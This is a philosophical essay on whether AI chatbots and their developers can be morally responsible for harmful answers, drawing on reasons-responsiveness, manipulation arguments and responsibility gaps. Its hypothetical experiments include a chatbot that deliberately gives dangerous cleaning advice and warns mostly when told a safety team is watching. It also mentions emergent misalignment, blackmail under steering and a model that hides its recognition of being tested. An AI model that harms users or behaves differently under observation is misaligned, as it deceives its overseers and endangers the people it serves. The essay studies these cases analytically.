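Coates and Swenson keep the low threshold for responsibility but add degrees above it. In their example, Marcia is depressed and stays on her couch instead of collecting a friend from the airport as she promised. She would have got up if the flat had been on fire or if somebody had offered her a million dollars, so she passes the threshold and bears some responsibility. Thomas breaks the same promise to watch a film he has already seen many times. He would have gone if something slightly duller had been on. Coates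 and Swenson hold that Thomas is more to blame because his situation would have had to change much less than Marcia's for his mechanism to react.

Agents can also differ in receptivity. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop, and each would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera. On Coates and Swenson's measure they are about equally reactive. Alexandra is still less to blame, because at her age she recognises fewer moral reasons and applies them less consistently.

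The remaining requirement, that the mechanism be the agent's own, excludes people who were secretly brainwashed into deliberating as they do. For Fischer, an agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for acting from it. She must believe certain things about herself, such as that her choices have effects in the world, and merely saying that she takes responsibility is not enough. A chatbot's apology is therefore weak evidence of ownership, since its training data contained many apologies. Researchers would do better to look for a state that represents the model as the source of its answers and affects what it does next.

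Models show some evidence of self-knowledge. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews experiments in which models described tendencies that fine-tuning had given them, and others in which models sometimes reported a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. The reports were unreliable, and knowing one's tendencies does not amount to regarding oneself as answerable for them. Whether training resembles brainwashing is a separate question that depends on the model's history.

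### Varying the reasons

Researchers can hold a model's mechanism fixed and change the reasons it is given, which philosophers can only imagine doing with a human being. They first use steering to find the features that the harmful answer depends on. They then add a strong moral reason to the prompt, check that the same features are still at work, and see whether the answer changes. They should also vary the strength of the reason. A chatbot that warns when a mixture could kill somebody, but not when it could blind them, would be rather like Eric. The researchers should switch off any outside filter that the company had installed but that never affected the original answer, because it played no more part in that answer than Black did in burning the barn.

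Sampling complicates the test, because a model would eventually give a warning by chance even if it ignored every reason. Finding one warning among thousands of answers would therefore prove nothing. Researchers need to compare the rates with and without the reason:

Δ = p(warning | reason present, K) − p(warning | reason absent, K)

K is the kind of mechanism that produced the original answer. If Δ is well above zero, and changing an irrelevant detail such as the bucket's colour has no similar effect, the mechanism probably reacts to that reason.

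Suppose three chatbots each tell a woman that two dangerous cleaning products can go in the same bucket. The first has a glitch that makes it approve whatever the user proposes after a "#", which she typed by accident. The second has a false belief that one of the products is plain soap, because the manufacturer changed the recipe after the chatbot was trained. The third has the harmful aim of getting beginners hurt. Researchers put four versions of the question, one of which mentions a baby, to each chatbot 500 times. For the version with the baby, they also record how often a representation of the danger helps cause the answer.

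| Measurement | Glitch | False belief | Harmful aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns in reply to the original question | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Warns when a baby is asleep in the room | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Warns when the user quotes a label saying the mixture is poisonous | 3% | 97% | 8% |
| Warns when the user says the company's safety team is reading | 2% | 4% | 71% |
| Danger to the baby is among the causes of the answer | 1% | 3% | 96% |

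Adding the baby hardly changes the answers of any of the three chatbots. Someone who tried only that version and saw only the outputs might conclude that none of them can respond to moral reasons.

That would be wrong about the chatbot with the false belief. It believed it was dealing with soapy water, and a sleeping baby is no reason to warn anybody about soapy water. Once the label corrects its belief, the chatbot nearly always gives a warning. This suggests that the mechanism can respond to reasons and that the chatbot's excuse is ignorance, as John's was when he pressed the treadmill button.

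The glitch persists whatever the user adds, but if the researchers delete the "#", the same chatbot gives a warning 98% of the time. The glitch excuses the chatbot for the answer it gives when the "#" is present, much as a sneeze would excuse the driver, but it doesn't exempt the chatbot from responsibility altogether.

The chatbot with the harmful aim internally represents the danger and gives the bad answer anyway. It can refrain from doing so, since it usually gives a warning when it expects to be found out. If it also recognises other dangers in a sensible pattern, it meets Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard. In this case the mechanistic explanation strengthens the case against the chatbot. Before the researchers looked inside, a defender could have blamed a glitch or an honest mistake. Their findings rule out both, just as an email can show that a factory manager knew about a leak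 he claimed to have missed.

It is less clear that fear of discovery is the right kind of reason to react to. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise moral reasons, but the one reason the agent reacts to can be purely selfish. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses psychopathy to argue against this part of the theory, and concludes that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two systems. If so, the 71% shows that the threat of discovery can deter the chatbot, but not that it could have held back for the baby's sake. People blame a burglar who would have stopped only for a police car, but they usually assume that he could also have stopped out of concern for the householder. Researchers could test whether the chatbot has a similar capacity by looking for any moral reason that changes its answer.

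### What counts as the same mechanism

The sentence about the safety team might also have triggered a different mechanism instead of giving the same one a new reason to respond to. To interpret the result, researchers have to know what counts as the same mechanism, and Fischer offers no general rule. He assumes that people have reliable intuitions about clear cases, such as the difference between deliberating and having a surgeon stimulate one's brain. Those intuitions don't help much with a neural network, where every answer passes through the same layers and a feature for danger might be active in recipes, thrillers and chemistry homework.

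Drawing the mechanism's boundary too widely would leave no room for excuses. If the mechanism were the whole network, the chatbot with the glitch would count as responsive, because the network gives a warning whenever the "#" is missing. The boundary can also be so narrow that nothing would count as responsible. If the mechanism were the exact pattern of activations, nobody could hold it fixed while changing the reasons, because any change to the prompt changes the pattern.

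The same difficulty arises for people. Coates and Swenson hold fixed Marcia's depressed reasoning. If they instead held fixed her reasoning in general, including how she reasons when she is well, she would seem almost as much to blame as Thomas.

A reasonable compromise is to hold fixed the process that weighs the reasons and let the representations of those reasons vary. A kitchen scale is the same mechanism whether it holds flour or sugar, but not if somebody replaces the spring. In the runs where the malicious chatbot gives a warning, researchers could check whether its harmful aim is still active. If it is, and the fear of discovery outweighs it, a single process weighed both. If the aim is inactive and features for a careful assistant produced the warning instead, the sentence switched the chatbot to another mechanism, and the 71% is not evidence about the one that gave the bad answer.

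This affects how to interpret experiments such as Dubiński and colleagues' tests of retrained models with and without a request for Python code. If different mechanisms produced the good and bad answers, the good answers are not evidence that the mechanism behind the bad ones could have responded to a reason.

Even with this compromise, researchers have some freedom in where they draw the boundary, and a company's lawyer might press for whichever boundary suits the client. Researchers should therefore choose the boundary before running the test, then check whether the verdict holds under other sensible choices. The verdict on the glitch would hold, because the route from the "#" to the approval is unresponsive to reasons under any boundary much narrower than the whole network.

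### Moral competence and the psychopath

If none of a model's mechanisms can respond to moral reasons, the model may be exempt from responsibility altogether, not just excused for a particular act. R. Jay Wallace thinks that a responsible agent must be able to grasp moral reasons and govern her conduct by them. Gary Watson similarly thinks that she must be able to act competently in moral matters and answer to others for what she does. It seems unfair to make moral demands of somebody who cannot understand them.

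Psychopaths are the usual test case. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes them as people of normal or high intelligence who can report what others consider wrong but feel no guilt or sympathy. Neil Levy concludes that they are not full moral agents, because they cannot appreciate moral reasons as moral and did not make themselves that way. McKenna agrees that people incapable of moral understanding are not responsible. But in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) suggests that psychopaths may be bad moral agents who understand what morality requires but don't care. Semler adds that if they are exempt, the reason might be their poor self-government rather than their lack of sympathy.

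Coates and Swenson raise a related problem about bigots. Some seem unaware that they have any reason to treat people equally, but most of us don't blame them less for it. The natural way to separate the cases is to ask whether the person could have recognised the reason with some effort. A bigot who notices at once when somebody treats his own family unfairly has the capacity to recognise such reasons and is failing to use it.

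A chatbot's fluency about ethics is no better evidence of moral competence than a psychopath's. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities that researchers could look for separately: noticing a morally relevant fact, treating it as a reason for or against an act, and changing the decision accordingly. For example, a model might have a feature representing "people think this is wrong" that affects its essays on ethics but not its advice. Such a model would resemble a psychopath who can only report other people's moral opinions.

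Semler also thinks that having moral concepts probably includes being able to tell moral rules from conventions. Most children accept that a teacher could let them wear pyjamas to school, but not that she could make it all right to hit a classmate. Researchers could test a chatbot for this ability by telling it that company policy now permits advice that poisons people. If it immediately stopped giving warnings, it was probably following a rule without understanding the reason for it.

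### Whether moral understanding requires feeling

Véliz thinks no algorithm could pass such tests in the sense that counts, because algorithms lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

1. To respond to a moral reason, an agent must understand its significance.
2. Nobody can understand what is wrong with hurting people without having felt some pain or pleasure.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
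4. So algorithms cannot respond to moral reasons and are not morally responsible.

If a woman asks a being that has never felt pain to get off her foot, it may do so, but Véliz doubts that it would be responding to her reason. She doesn't think the being needs to have felt the same pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She also doesn't think sentience is enough, since psychopaths are sentient.

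Véliz also wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that people can only programme it. That contrast no longer fits language models well, because users regularly change a chatbot's answer by giving it a reason in ordinary words. She could reply that the words are just more input, but her case would then rest on the claim about feeling.

Semler rejects premise 2. A being without feelings could still know that people try to avoid pain, that causing it is bad, and how pain affects their lives. Nobody knows what pain is like for an octopus, yet people can understand why it is wrong to hurt one. Semler imagines that a being without experiences injures somebody, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Its inability to feel the victim's pain does not seem to excuse it.

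The octopus is a weaker example than it looks, because people may be extrapolating from their own pain, which is what Véliz thinks moral understanding requires. Semler acknowledges that every known being with moral understanding is conscious, so the argument is partly speculative. But Véliz still has to explain why experience of minor pain would give someone insight into torture or exile that thorough knowledge of the victims would not, so neither side has established much about premise 2.

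Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge which non-human things are moral agents without knowing which of them are conscious. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow. People could recognise gold for centuries before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, yet a metal must have the right atomic number to be gold.

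If Véliz is right, a chatbot could respond perfectly to every change of reasons and still be exempt from responsibility because it lacks feeling. Explaining one harmful answer in terms of features would not establish that the chatbot lacks feeling.

### Whether a responsible agent must be punishable

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also makes feeling a condition of responsibility, but his argument is based on punishment. To hold a machine responsible is to regard it as an appropriate target of blame and punishment, so it must at least be possible to imagine punishing it. Sparrow argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If it later turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. He doesn't expect machines to meet this condition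 in the foreseeable future. He compares them to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but cannot understand the connection between their crimes and a punishment.

*Punishing Robots* replies that most of the purposes of punishment don't require suffering. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, rehabilitate it by retraining it, and deter it by threatening its goals. For example, a robot might be ordered to clear a house of armed enemies without killing more than three unarmed people. Each unarmed person it kills brings it closer to that limit, so it has a reason to avoid killing any. Only retribution is impossible, and the paper gives that little weight compared with the lives such robots might save.

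This answers a worry about using the robots, but it doesn't show that a robot could deserve blame. Surgeons rehabilitated the Virginia schoolteacher by removing his tumour, but the operation wasn't a punishment. The paper also accepts Sparrow's link between being responsible and being liable to punishment. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (2023) goes further, arguing that engineers will one day be able to build robots that respond to moral considerations and criticism, and that such robots would be blameworthy.

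The weaker part of Sparrow's argument is the link between suffering and responsibility. Suppose a rare brain disease left a woman unable to suffer but still able to reason normally. If she poisoned a colleague to get his job, knowing what it would do to his children, no punishment could hurt her, but his family would be right to blame her and demand an explanation. Semler similarly argues that praise intended to make an agent happy would be wasted on one without feelings, but that the agent might still have earned it. So an inability to suffer may rule out retribution without ruling out all accountability.

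### Whether researchers could ever find the missing condition

Fenoglio denies that any experiment on a model could show that it is accountable. He argues that an agent can make a commitment only if it has a social position in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and stop taking its word. No evidence about a model's behaviour or self-monitoring can establish that it has such a position, he argues, although future institutions might conceivably provide one. But nobody dares to challenge or sanction an absolute monarch, and he is still responsible for his cruelty. He seems to be responsible because he could understand a challenge and answer it, and researchers can test whether a model has that ability.

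Most other arguments for exempting machines name a capacity that they lack. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, list many candidates, including deliberation, empathy, self-control and the recognition of normative reasons. They observe that roboticists usually reply by promising the missing capacity in the next generation of robots. Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could supply every capacity on the list. They think a robot might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired them.

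## Whether having been designed or trained removes responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä's doubt is about a robot's history, so tracing behaviour to training data is more directly relevant to it than describing the model's features. If researchers traced the chatbot's habit of misleading beginners to a humour forum that the company's engineers had chosen, its defender could say that it shouldn't have to answer for a character other people gave it. But parents and teachers shape people too, so the defender has to explain why training excuses a chatbot more than an upbringing excuses a person.

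### Ann, Beth and the engineered robot

Hakli and Mäkelä rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has thought for years about what matters to her and prefers a more varied life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, and when persuasion fails, he secretly hires brainwashers to erase Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth now loves her long days in the office, and approves of them when she reflects. Mele calls the women "psychological twins" because they no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way. He thinks Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself by values of her own, and Beth is not, so he concludes that autonomy depends on a person's history.

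In Mele's account, a value is not authentically an agent's own if it is compelled, meaning that she cannot get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and did not arrange this herself. A value can be compelled from the start, as when a devil creates somebody with fixed values. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this account to robots.

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
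2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on compelled values.
3. A robot needs some built-in goal, such as a reward function to maximise, before it can do or learn anything.
4. Engineers choose that goal, and the robot cannot shed it.
5. So the robot's responsibility is undermined for whatever it does because of that goal.

The robot's ability to learn would not make it responsible, because the built-in goal guides the learning. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, contrast the robot with a mercenary who was raised by a tyrannical soldier but becomes sick of killing, gives up almost everything he once valued and turns into a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change in this way. They add that robots cannot be even partly responsible if they cannot be moral agents.

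Step 3 fits language models less well than it fits a robot programmed to maximise something. A chatbot gets scores for its answers only during reinforcement learning. It may have learned to want high scores, to want to help people, or to want nothing. Someone whose teacher gave gold stars for neat handwriting may still write neatly at forty without wanting a star. Researchers cannot infer a fixed goal from the training procedure, so they would have to look for one inside the model.

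Step 2 is also too strong, because it would excuse a great many people. Most parents never arranged to love their children and could not stop if they tried. A father who bribes an examiner for his daughter's sake acts on a value he cannot shed, but people still blame him, because he could have loved her without bribing anyone. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution gave him this love whereas engineers gave the robot its goal, since they say a compelled value need not come from an agent.

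*Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (Mele 2025) gives them less support than the example of Beth seems to. Mele defends a narrower excuse, which applies to someone whose values manipulators have suddenly reversed without his consent. For years his old values, for which he was responsible, would have kept him from even wanting to do what he now does. After the manipulation, he either cannot bring himself to act differently or could do so only because of values that the manipulators installed. Beth's case is of this general kind, but a newly made agent has no earlier values to lose. Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values, any of which she can shed. He thinks that if such a being is possible, she could be responsible for the first thing she does.

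### Professor Plum and the zygote

Derk Pereboom tries to show that it makes no difference whether manipulators changed an agent or made him that way from the start. In his four cases, which Matheson sets out in *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015), Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. He does not act from an irresistible desire, he approves of what he wants, and he usually acts morally when his selfish reasons are weaker. He also meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard of moderate responsiveness to reasons. The cases differ only in how he came to reason selfishly.

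1. **Radio control.** Neuroscientists created Plum and can produce his mental states from moment to moment with radio-like technology. They press buttons that make his reasoning selfish just before he thinks about White.
2. **Programming.** Neuroscientists created Plum but cannot control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons in a way that leads him to kill White in these circumstances.
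3. **Upbringing.** Plum is an ordinary human being whose home and community trained him rigorously when he was too young to resist. The training made him just as selfish, and it leads him to kill.
4. **Ordinary determinism.** Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and turned out equally selfish.

Pereboom expects people to judge that the radio-controlled Plum is not responsible. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so the ordinary Plum is not responsible either, and compatibilism is false. One objection is that other people manipulated Plum in every case except the last. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance. He thinks Plum would still not be responsible, and that the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

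The upbringing case most resembles the training of a language model, because the community gives Plum a general way of reasoning that later leads to a particular act. It also involves no imaginary technology. JoJo, the dictator's son, had roughly this kind of upbringing, and philosophers already disagree about whether he is to blame.

Mele's own design case leaves out the long training. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Because she knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe, she can assemble a zygote in a woman called Mary that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. Ernie is healthy, well informed and self-controlled, and he acts because he has thought the matter over and judged the action best. In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer quotes the argument that Mele builds on this case.

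1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal one does.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele has not endorsed the conclusion, because he is undecided about step 1. Greene and Cohen's Mr Puppet is a cruder version of Ernie, since Mr Puppet's maker also has to script his upbringing. Mele stipulates that any values Ernie cannot shed play no part in motivating the act, so anyone who thinks Ernie is innocent needs a reason other than Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about compelled values.

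No developer can foresee a model's behaviour as precisely as Diana foresees Ernie's. Training changes how often a model gives certain kinds of answers, but nobody can deduce from it what the model will say to a particular user. If Ernie seems innocent because Diana foresaw what he would do, the example has little bearing on chatbots.

### The hard line

Philosophers who give a "hard-line" reply to these arguments accept that the manipulated or designed agent is responsible. Those who give a "soft-line" reply grant that the agent is not responsible, and look for a relevant difference between him and ordinary people. Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson take the hard line. They think responsibility depends on what an agent is like now, however the agent came to be that way.

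Michael McKenna defends the hard line by running Pereboom's argument backwards. He starts with the ordinary Plum, whom a compatibilist has no reason to excuse, and argues that if no two neighbouring cases differ, it is not clear that the radio-controlled Plum is innocent either. Fischer makes a similar argument about Ernie. In his version, Ernie is born to Mary and her partner John after their contraception fails, and thirty years later he does exactly what he did in Mele's story. The failed contraception plainly doesn't affect whether he is to blame. Fischer thinks it would also make no difference if the couple had wanted a baby, or even if they had timed the conception so that Ernie would do this, and replacing the couple with Diana changes only who had the intention.

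Fischer concludes that Mele's argument shows at most that Ernie and ordinary people are alike, and that a philosopher's verdict on both depends on which of them she considers first. He calls this a stalemate. He is persuasive on the narrower point that a creator's intentions don't matter. If Ernie found a letter in which his parents had predicted and hoped for his crime, it would not give him a defence.

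Cova concludes in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases do not support the zygote argument. Those intuitions could be wrong, but step 1 relies on readers finding it intuitive that Ernie is innocent.

For a hard-liner, the history of a chatbot's training matters only as evidence about what the chatbot is like now. It might show that the chatbot learned to recite moral opinions without learning to act on them. If the chatbot met all the other conditions for responsibility, the hard-liner would blame it for a malicious answer even if its developers had planned the malice.

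### The soft line

Many soft-liners excuse only the radio-controlled Plum. Matheson discusses Demetriou's objection that Plum is not acting at all while the neuroscientists produce his every state, and replies that they control him only some of the time, so he can still be an agent. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) offers another soft-line reply limited to this case. Pereboom explains in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer excuses the radio-controlled Plum, because the mechanism behind the murder is not Plum's own, but holds the programmed Plum responsible, because the neuroscientists intervened only at the start of his life.

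For language models, Fischer's distinction would separate steering from training. A researcher who strengthens the "desperate" pattern while a model is writing is acting much like the neuroscientists with their buttons. If the model blackmails someone only under steering, the blackmail is poor evidence of what it would do without steering. The joke feature is different because it came from training that ended before the woman asked about the bucket.

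Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, would excuse the chatbot anyway, because he regards design as covert manipulation. He distinguishes between limiting what an agent can do and determining what it wants. If somebody secretly arranges things so that a man can only harm his neighbour, by stealing from him or slandering him, the man may still be to blame, because he may want to do it, but he is not to blame if the manipulator implants the wish to harm. Courtenage argues that designers do this to machines by building in a goal and the beliefs and desires that serve it.

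Courtenage doesn't think a machine can become responsible by rewriting its own code, because its design would supply the standards it used to decide what to change. He doesn't think randomness would make it responsible either, since the designers decided to include it. People design companies too, but he thinks a company can be responsible because its members bring their own values. For example, a board can adopt an environmental policy that the founders never imagined.

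His point about rewriting code would also count against the mercenary. As in Strawson's regress, the mercenary must have relied on values he already had to reject his father's.

Courtenage allows one exception. If engineers told a robot only to make people happy by being happy itself, and left it to learn how, their influence might be weak enough for the robot to be responsible. He doesn't say how weak it would have to be, or how to measure it. Influence could be measured by how much the designers specified, in which case it is weak in emergent misalignment, because the training examples contained only code. It is strong if the measure is how much the designers' actions changed what the agent values. The second measure fits the comparison with manipulation better, because Beth would be no freer if the brainwashers had been trying to make her tidy and had made her industrious by mistake.

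In his 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen looks for a more exact difference between designed agents and ordinary people. He adapts an idea of Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define the causal source of an act as the factor most reliably connected with it across different circumstances. When a woman drives home, the source is usually her own decision. If a kidnapper would have taken her home whatever she decided, the source is his plan. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent is not responsible for an act if the act's causal source is something another agent did. Robyn Repko Waller's similar proposal also requires the other agent to have intended the act. Gudmunsen drops this requirement because people can also manipulate others as a foreseen side effect.

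Gudmunsen's rule excuses an agent only when the source of its act is another agent. So if an electrical field, instead of the dean's brainwashers, had given Beth her new values, she would be responsible for acting on them. Gudmunsen accepts this, but it is hard to believe, because in both cases she wakes up without the values she spent years working out, and what caused the loss makes no difference to her.

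Gudmunsen concluded in 2023 that no system built with current machine learning methods could be responsible, because its designers' choices would be the source of what it did. He suggested letting artificial organisms evolve instead. In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), he emphasises a more permissive conclusion, that every mainstream theory of responsibility allows designed agents to be responsible, although some theories make such agents much harder to build. If the hard line is right, engineers need only give the agent the right capacities. If having compelled values excuses an agent, engineers must also leave it able to revise its values. If Gudmunsen's own rule is right, they must give up so much control that their choices no longer explain what the agent does, and few companies would want such a product.

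### Intended, accidental and absorbed dispositions

Three hypothetical chatbots show how these views differ. One company deliberately trains its chatbot to talk customers out of refunds they are owed. Another trains its chatbot on cheap, insecure code and accidentally makes it malicious about everything. A third trains its chatbot on ordinary web text, and the chatbot picks up contempt for beginners from it. In this example, all three chatbots have every capacity that responsibility requires, and earlier causes fully determine their answers.

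| View | Intended: refusing refunds | Accidental: general malice | Absorbed: contempt for beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard line | No excuse | No excuse | No excuse |
| Pereboom | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | Excused if it comes from a built-in goal | Excused if it comes from a built-in goal | Excused if it comes from a built-in goal |
| Courtenage | Excused | Depends on how he measures weak design | Depends on how he measures weak design |
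| Waller | Less to blame | No excuse | No excuse |
| Gudmunsen's 2023 rule | Excused | Depends on the causal source | Depends on the causal source |

Hard-liners, Pereboom, and Hakli and Mäkelä apply the same test to all three chatbots, because none of them thinks the developer's intentions matter. Waller has to distinguish the first chatbot from the others. Courtenage and Gudmunsen may have to as well, depending on facts about the training.

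Experiments can help identify the causal source of the accidental malice. Training on secure code did not make GPT-4o malicious, so the choice of examples mattered. But Nadaf's deletions suggest that what a model has already learned can matter too. Deery and Nahmias allow that an act may occasionally have two equally strong sources.

Gudmunsen argues that designers are usually the source because they would have adjusted the design to get the same result if circumstances had been different. This is true of the company that wanted to avoid paying refunds, which would have tried again if its first attempt had produced a generous chatbot. The company with the malicious chatbot would instead have trained the malice away, so although its choice of data caused the malice, its aims did not reliably lead to it.

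The source of the absorbed contempt is harder to find. Deleting one joke from the forum would probably change nothing, so no single author is the source. The source might be the company's decision to include the forum, but that decision made little difference if contempt for beginners is so common online that the chatbot would have learned it from any large collection of text. The chatbot would then be like someone who picked up the prejudices of her town as a child. Most people make some allowance for such a person, but they do not excuse everything she says.

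Mele's narrower excuse applies only if training replaced values the agent already had. A model has no values before pretraining, so pretraining cannot replace any. Fine-tuning a helpful assistant on insecure code is more like what the dean did to Beth. But the assistant would not qualify for the excuse unless it had been responsible for its earlier helpfulness, which its developers also trained into it. The company can also keep running the old version alongside the new one, so it may have created a second agent instead of changing the first.

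The chatbot's defender therefore needs to show more than that its values came from somebody else's choices. She would have a better case if the training had overwritten values that the chatbot had developed for itself, or had left it with a goal that it could not revise and could not pursue without doing harm. If she argues only that earlier causes gave the chatbot its character, she is making Pereboom's argument, which would excuse the company's engineers too.

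### Whether the designer's responsibility reduces the agent's

Blaming the developer need not reduce the blame on the model, because people don't treat accomplices as if they were dividing a fixed amount of blame. If a woman pays a man to kill her husband, both of them are guilty of murder, and the killer would be no less guilty if her sister had paid half the fee. Compensation does have to be divided, because an injured person should not collect the same hospital bill twice.

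On the hard line, Ernie is likewise fully to blame for what he does, even though Diana is also to blame for arranging it. A designer's involvement can reduce an agent's blame only by affecting something that the agent's responsibility depends on. If a developer trained a chatbot to believe that a poisonous mixture was harmless, the false belief would excuse the chatbot, just as it would if the chatbot had picked it up from an outdated label.

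Waller disagrees. She thinks people deserve less blame when someone else intended their act and intervened to bring it about. Her view has some appeal when the agent is young. If a mother trains her son to steal, she seems to bear most of the blame when he is nine, and he seems to bear much more of it at thirty. But his growing ability to understand what he is doing and to stop explains this change better than his mother's intention, which stays the same. She also remains just as guilty for training him.

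Excusing the model does not automatically make its developer guilty. The developer may be the only candidate left for blame, but still has to meet the conditions of control and knowledge. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that programmers are often surprised by what their systems do after learning, so the developer may also have an excuse.

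## What an explanation does to the developer's responsibility

The speaker at the meeting thought an explanation of the chatbot's answer would clear the company of responsibility. Philosophers who write about AI have mostly worried instead that developers will escape blame because nobody can explain or predict what their systems do.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. If a lawnmower throws a stone through a window, the person to blame is either the user who ignored the manual or the manufacturer who built the machine badly. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which its manufacturer can neither foresee nor fully control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

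Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon chooses to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thought its programmers would not be to blame if they had warned the army that it might attack the wrong targets. Blaming them, he thought, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thought it equally unfair to blame an officer for a target the weapon had picked, and he didn't think the weapon itself could be responsible. Since that left nobody to hold responsible, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

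Both arguments assume that developers fail the control and knowledge conditions, but an explanation can help developers meet these conditions. If a company knows that jokes about cleaning products can end up in its chatbot's safety advice, it can foresee the bucket accident. If the company also knows which feature is involved, or which examples would correct the behaviour, it can act to prevent the accident. Buddeberg adds that a human supervisor can't justify an AI system's result if nobody understands how the system reached it. At best, the supervisor can explain why people chose to use the system.

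So explanations tend to narrow the gap, contrary to what the speaker assumed. But a developer can act only on what it learns in time, and most explanations of harmful outputs come after the harm.

### Before and after release

In the 1940s doctors gave premature babies large amounts of oxygen to help them breathe, and thousands of the babies went blind. In 1954 a controlled trial confirmed that the oxygen was the cause. Oxygen was just as harmful before the trial, but a doctor who used it freely in 1945 had a good defence that was no longer available to a doctor who did so in 1960.

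Emergent misalignment has a similar history. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that experts surveyed before publication had failed to predict Betley and colleagues' results. A company that trained a model on insecure code in 2023 could hardly have foreseen that the model would start praising Nazis, but a company that does it now cannot use that excuse.

The discovery of the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o in 2025 doesn't show that the developer could have found it earlier. When Wang and colleagues searched for the feature, they already knew that the model had gone wrong and which questions brought out the bad answers. A developer preparing a release has the same millions of features to look through but no particular failure to explain. This difference is easy to overlook when reading a successful investigation, because the cause looks obvious once somebody has found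 it.

Developers don't need to know the mechanism to foresee the harm. A cook who leaves raw chicken in the sun all afternoon is to blame for the food poisoning even if she has never heard of salmonella. Researchers had known since 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, even when the new examples looked harmless. So a company that fine-tuned a model in 2024 had reason to repeat its safety tests afterwards, and a few dozen ordinary questions might have shown that something was wrong. If the company skipped those tests, not knowing about persona features would not excuse it.

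New methods also change what a careful developer can be expected to find before release. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies model diffing to individual neurons in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden faults, including emergent misalignment, and this helped an auditor find them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains a model to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. In 2023 nobody could have blamed a developer for failing to run such checks, but leaving them out will be harder to justify as they become cheaper and more reliable.

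The standard rises further once a developer knows about a particular fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train ten known faults out of a model, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the model's abilities, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Public tests already existed for these faults, so the results don't show that developers can remove a fault nobody has described. But they make it hard for a company to claim that a fault it had already measured was beyond its control.

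### Earlier choices and wilful ignorance

The engineers exercised whatever control they had over the chatbot's answer months before the woman asked her question. In such cases, philosophers trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame him for the crash because he chose to drink before driving.

Tracing also applies to ignorance. In a 1983 article on culpable ignorance, Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal, which explains the danger. He means well when he treats the baby, so if he is to blame, it is because he failed to read the journal earlier.

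The earlier choice must have been a bad one given what the person could have foreseen at the time. Manuel Vargas objects to careless tracing with the story of Jeff, who at fifteen sets out to become a jerk because jerks seem to be popular. He succeeds, and years later he is needlessly rude to employees he has to lay off. A fifteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen that, so Jeff's responsibility for his rudeness is hard to trace back to his decision. The same objection would protect the engineer who included the humour forum in good faith, but not the manager who cut the safety review short, because a review is meant to find problems that nobody has thought of.

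Ignorance is worse when people choose it. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man had driven a car across the Mexican border with marijuana in a secret compartment. He said he had noticed the compartment but didn't know what was in it. The court held that he could be convicted as if he had known, provided he had deliberately avoided finding out. A manager at an AI company would be in much the same position if she told her staff to put off a safety test until after the launch because she suspected the model would fail.

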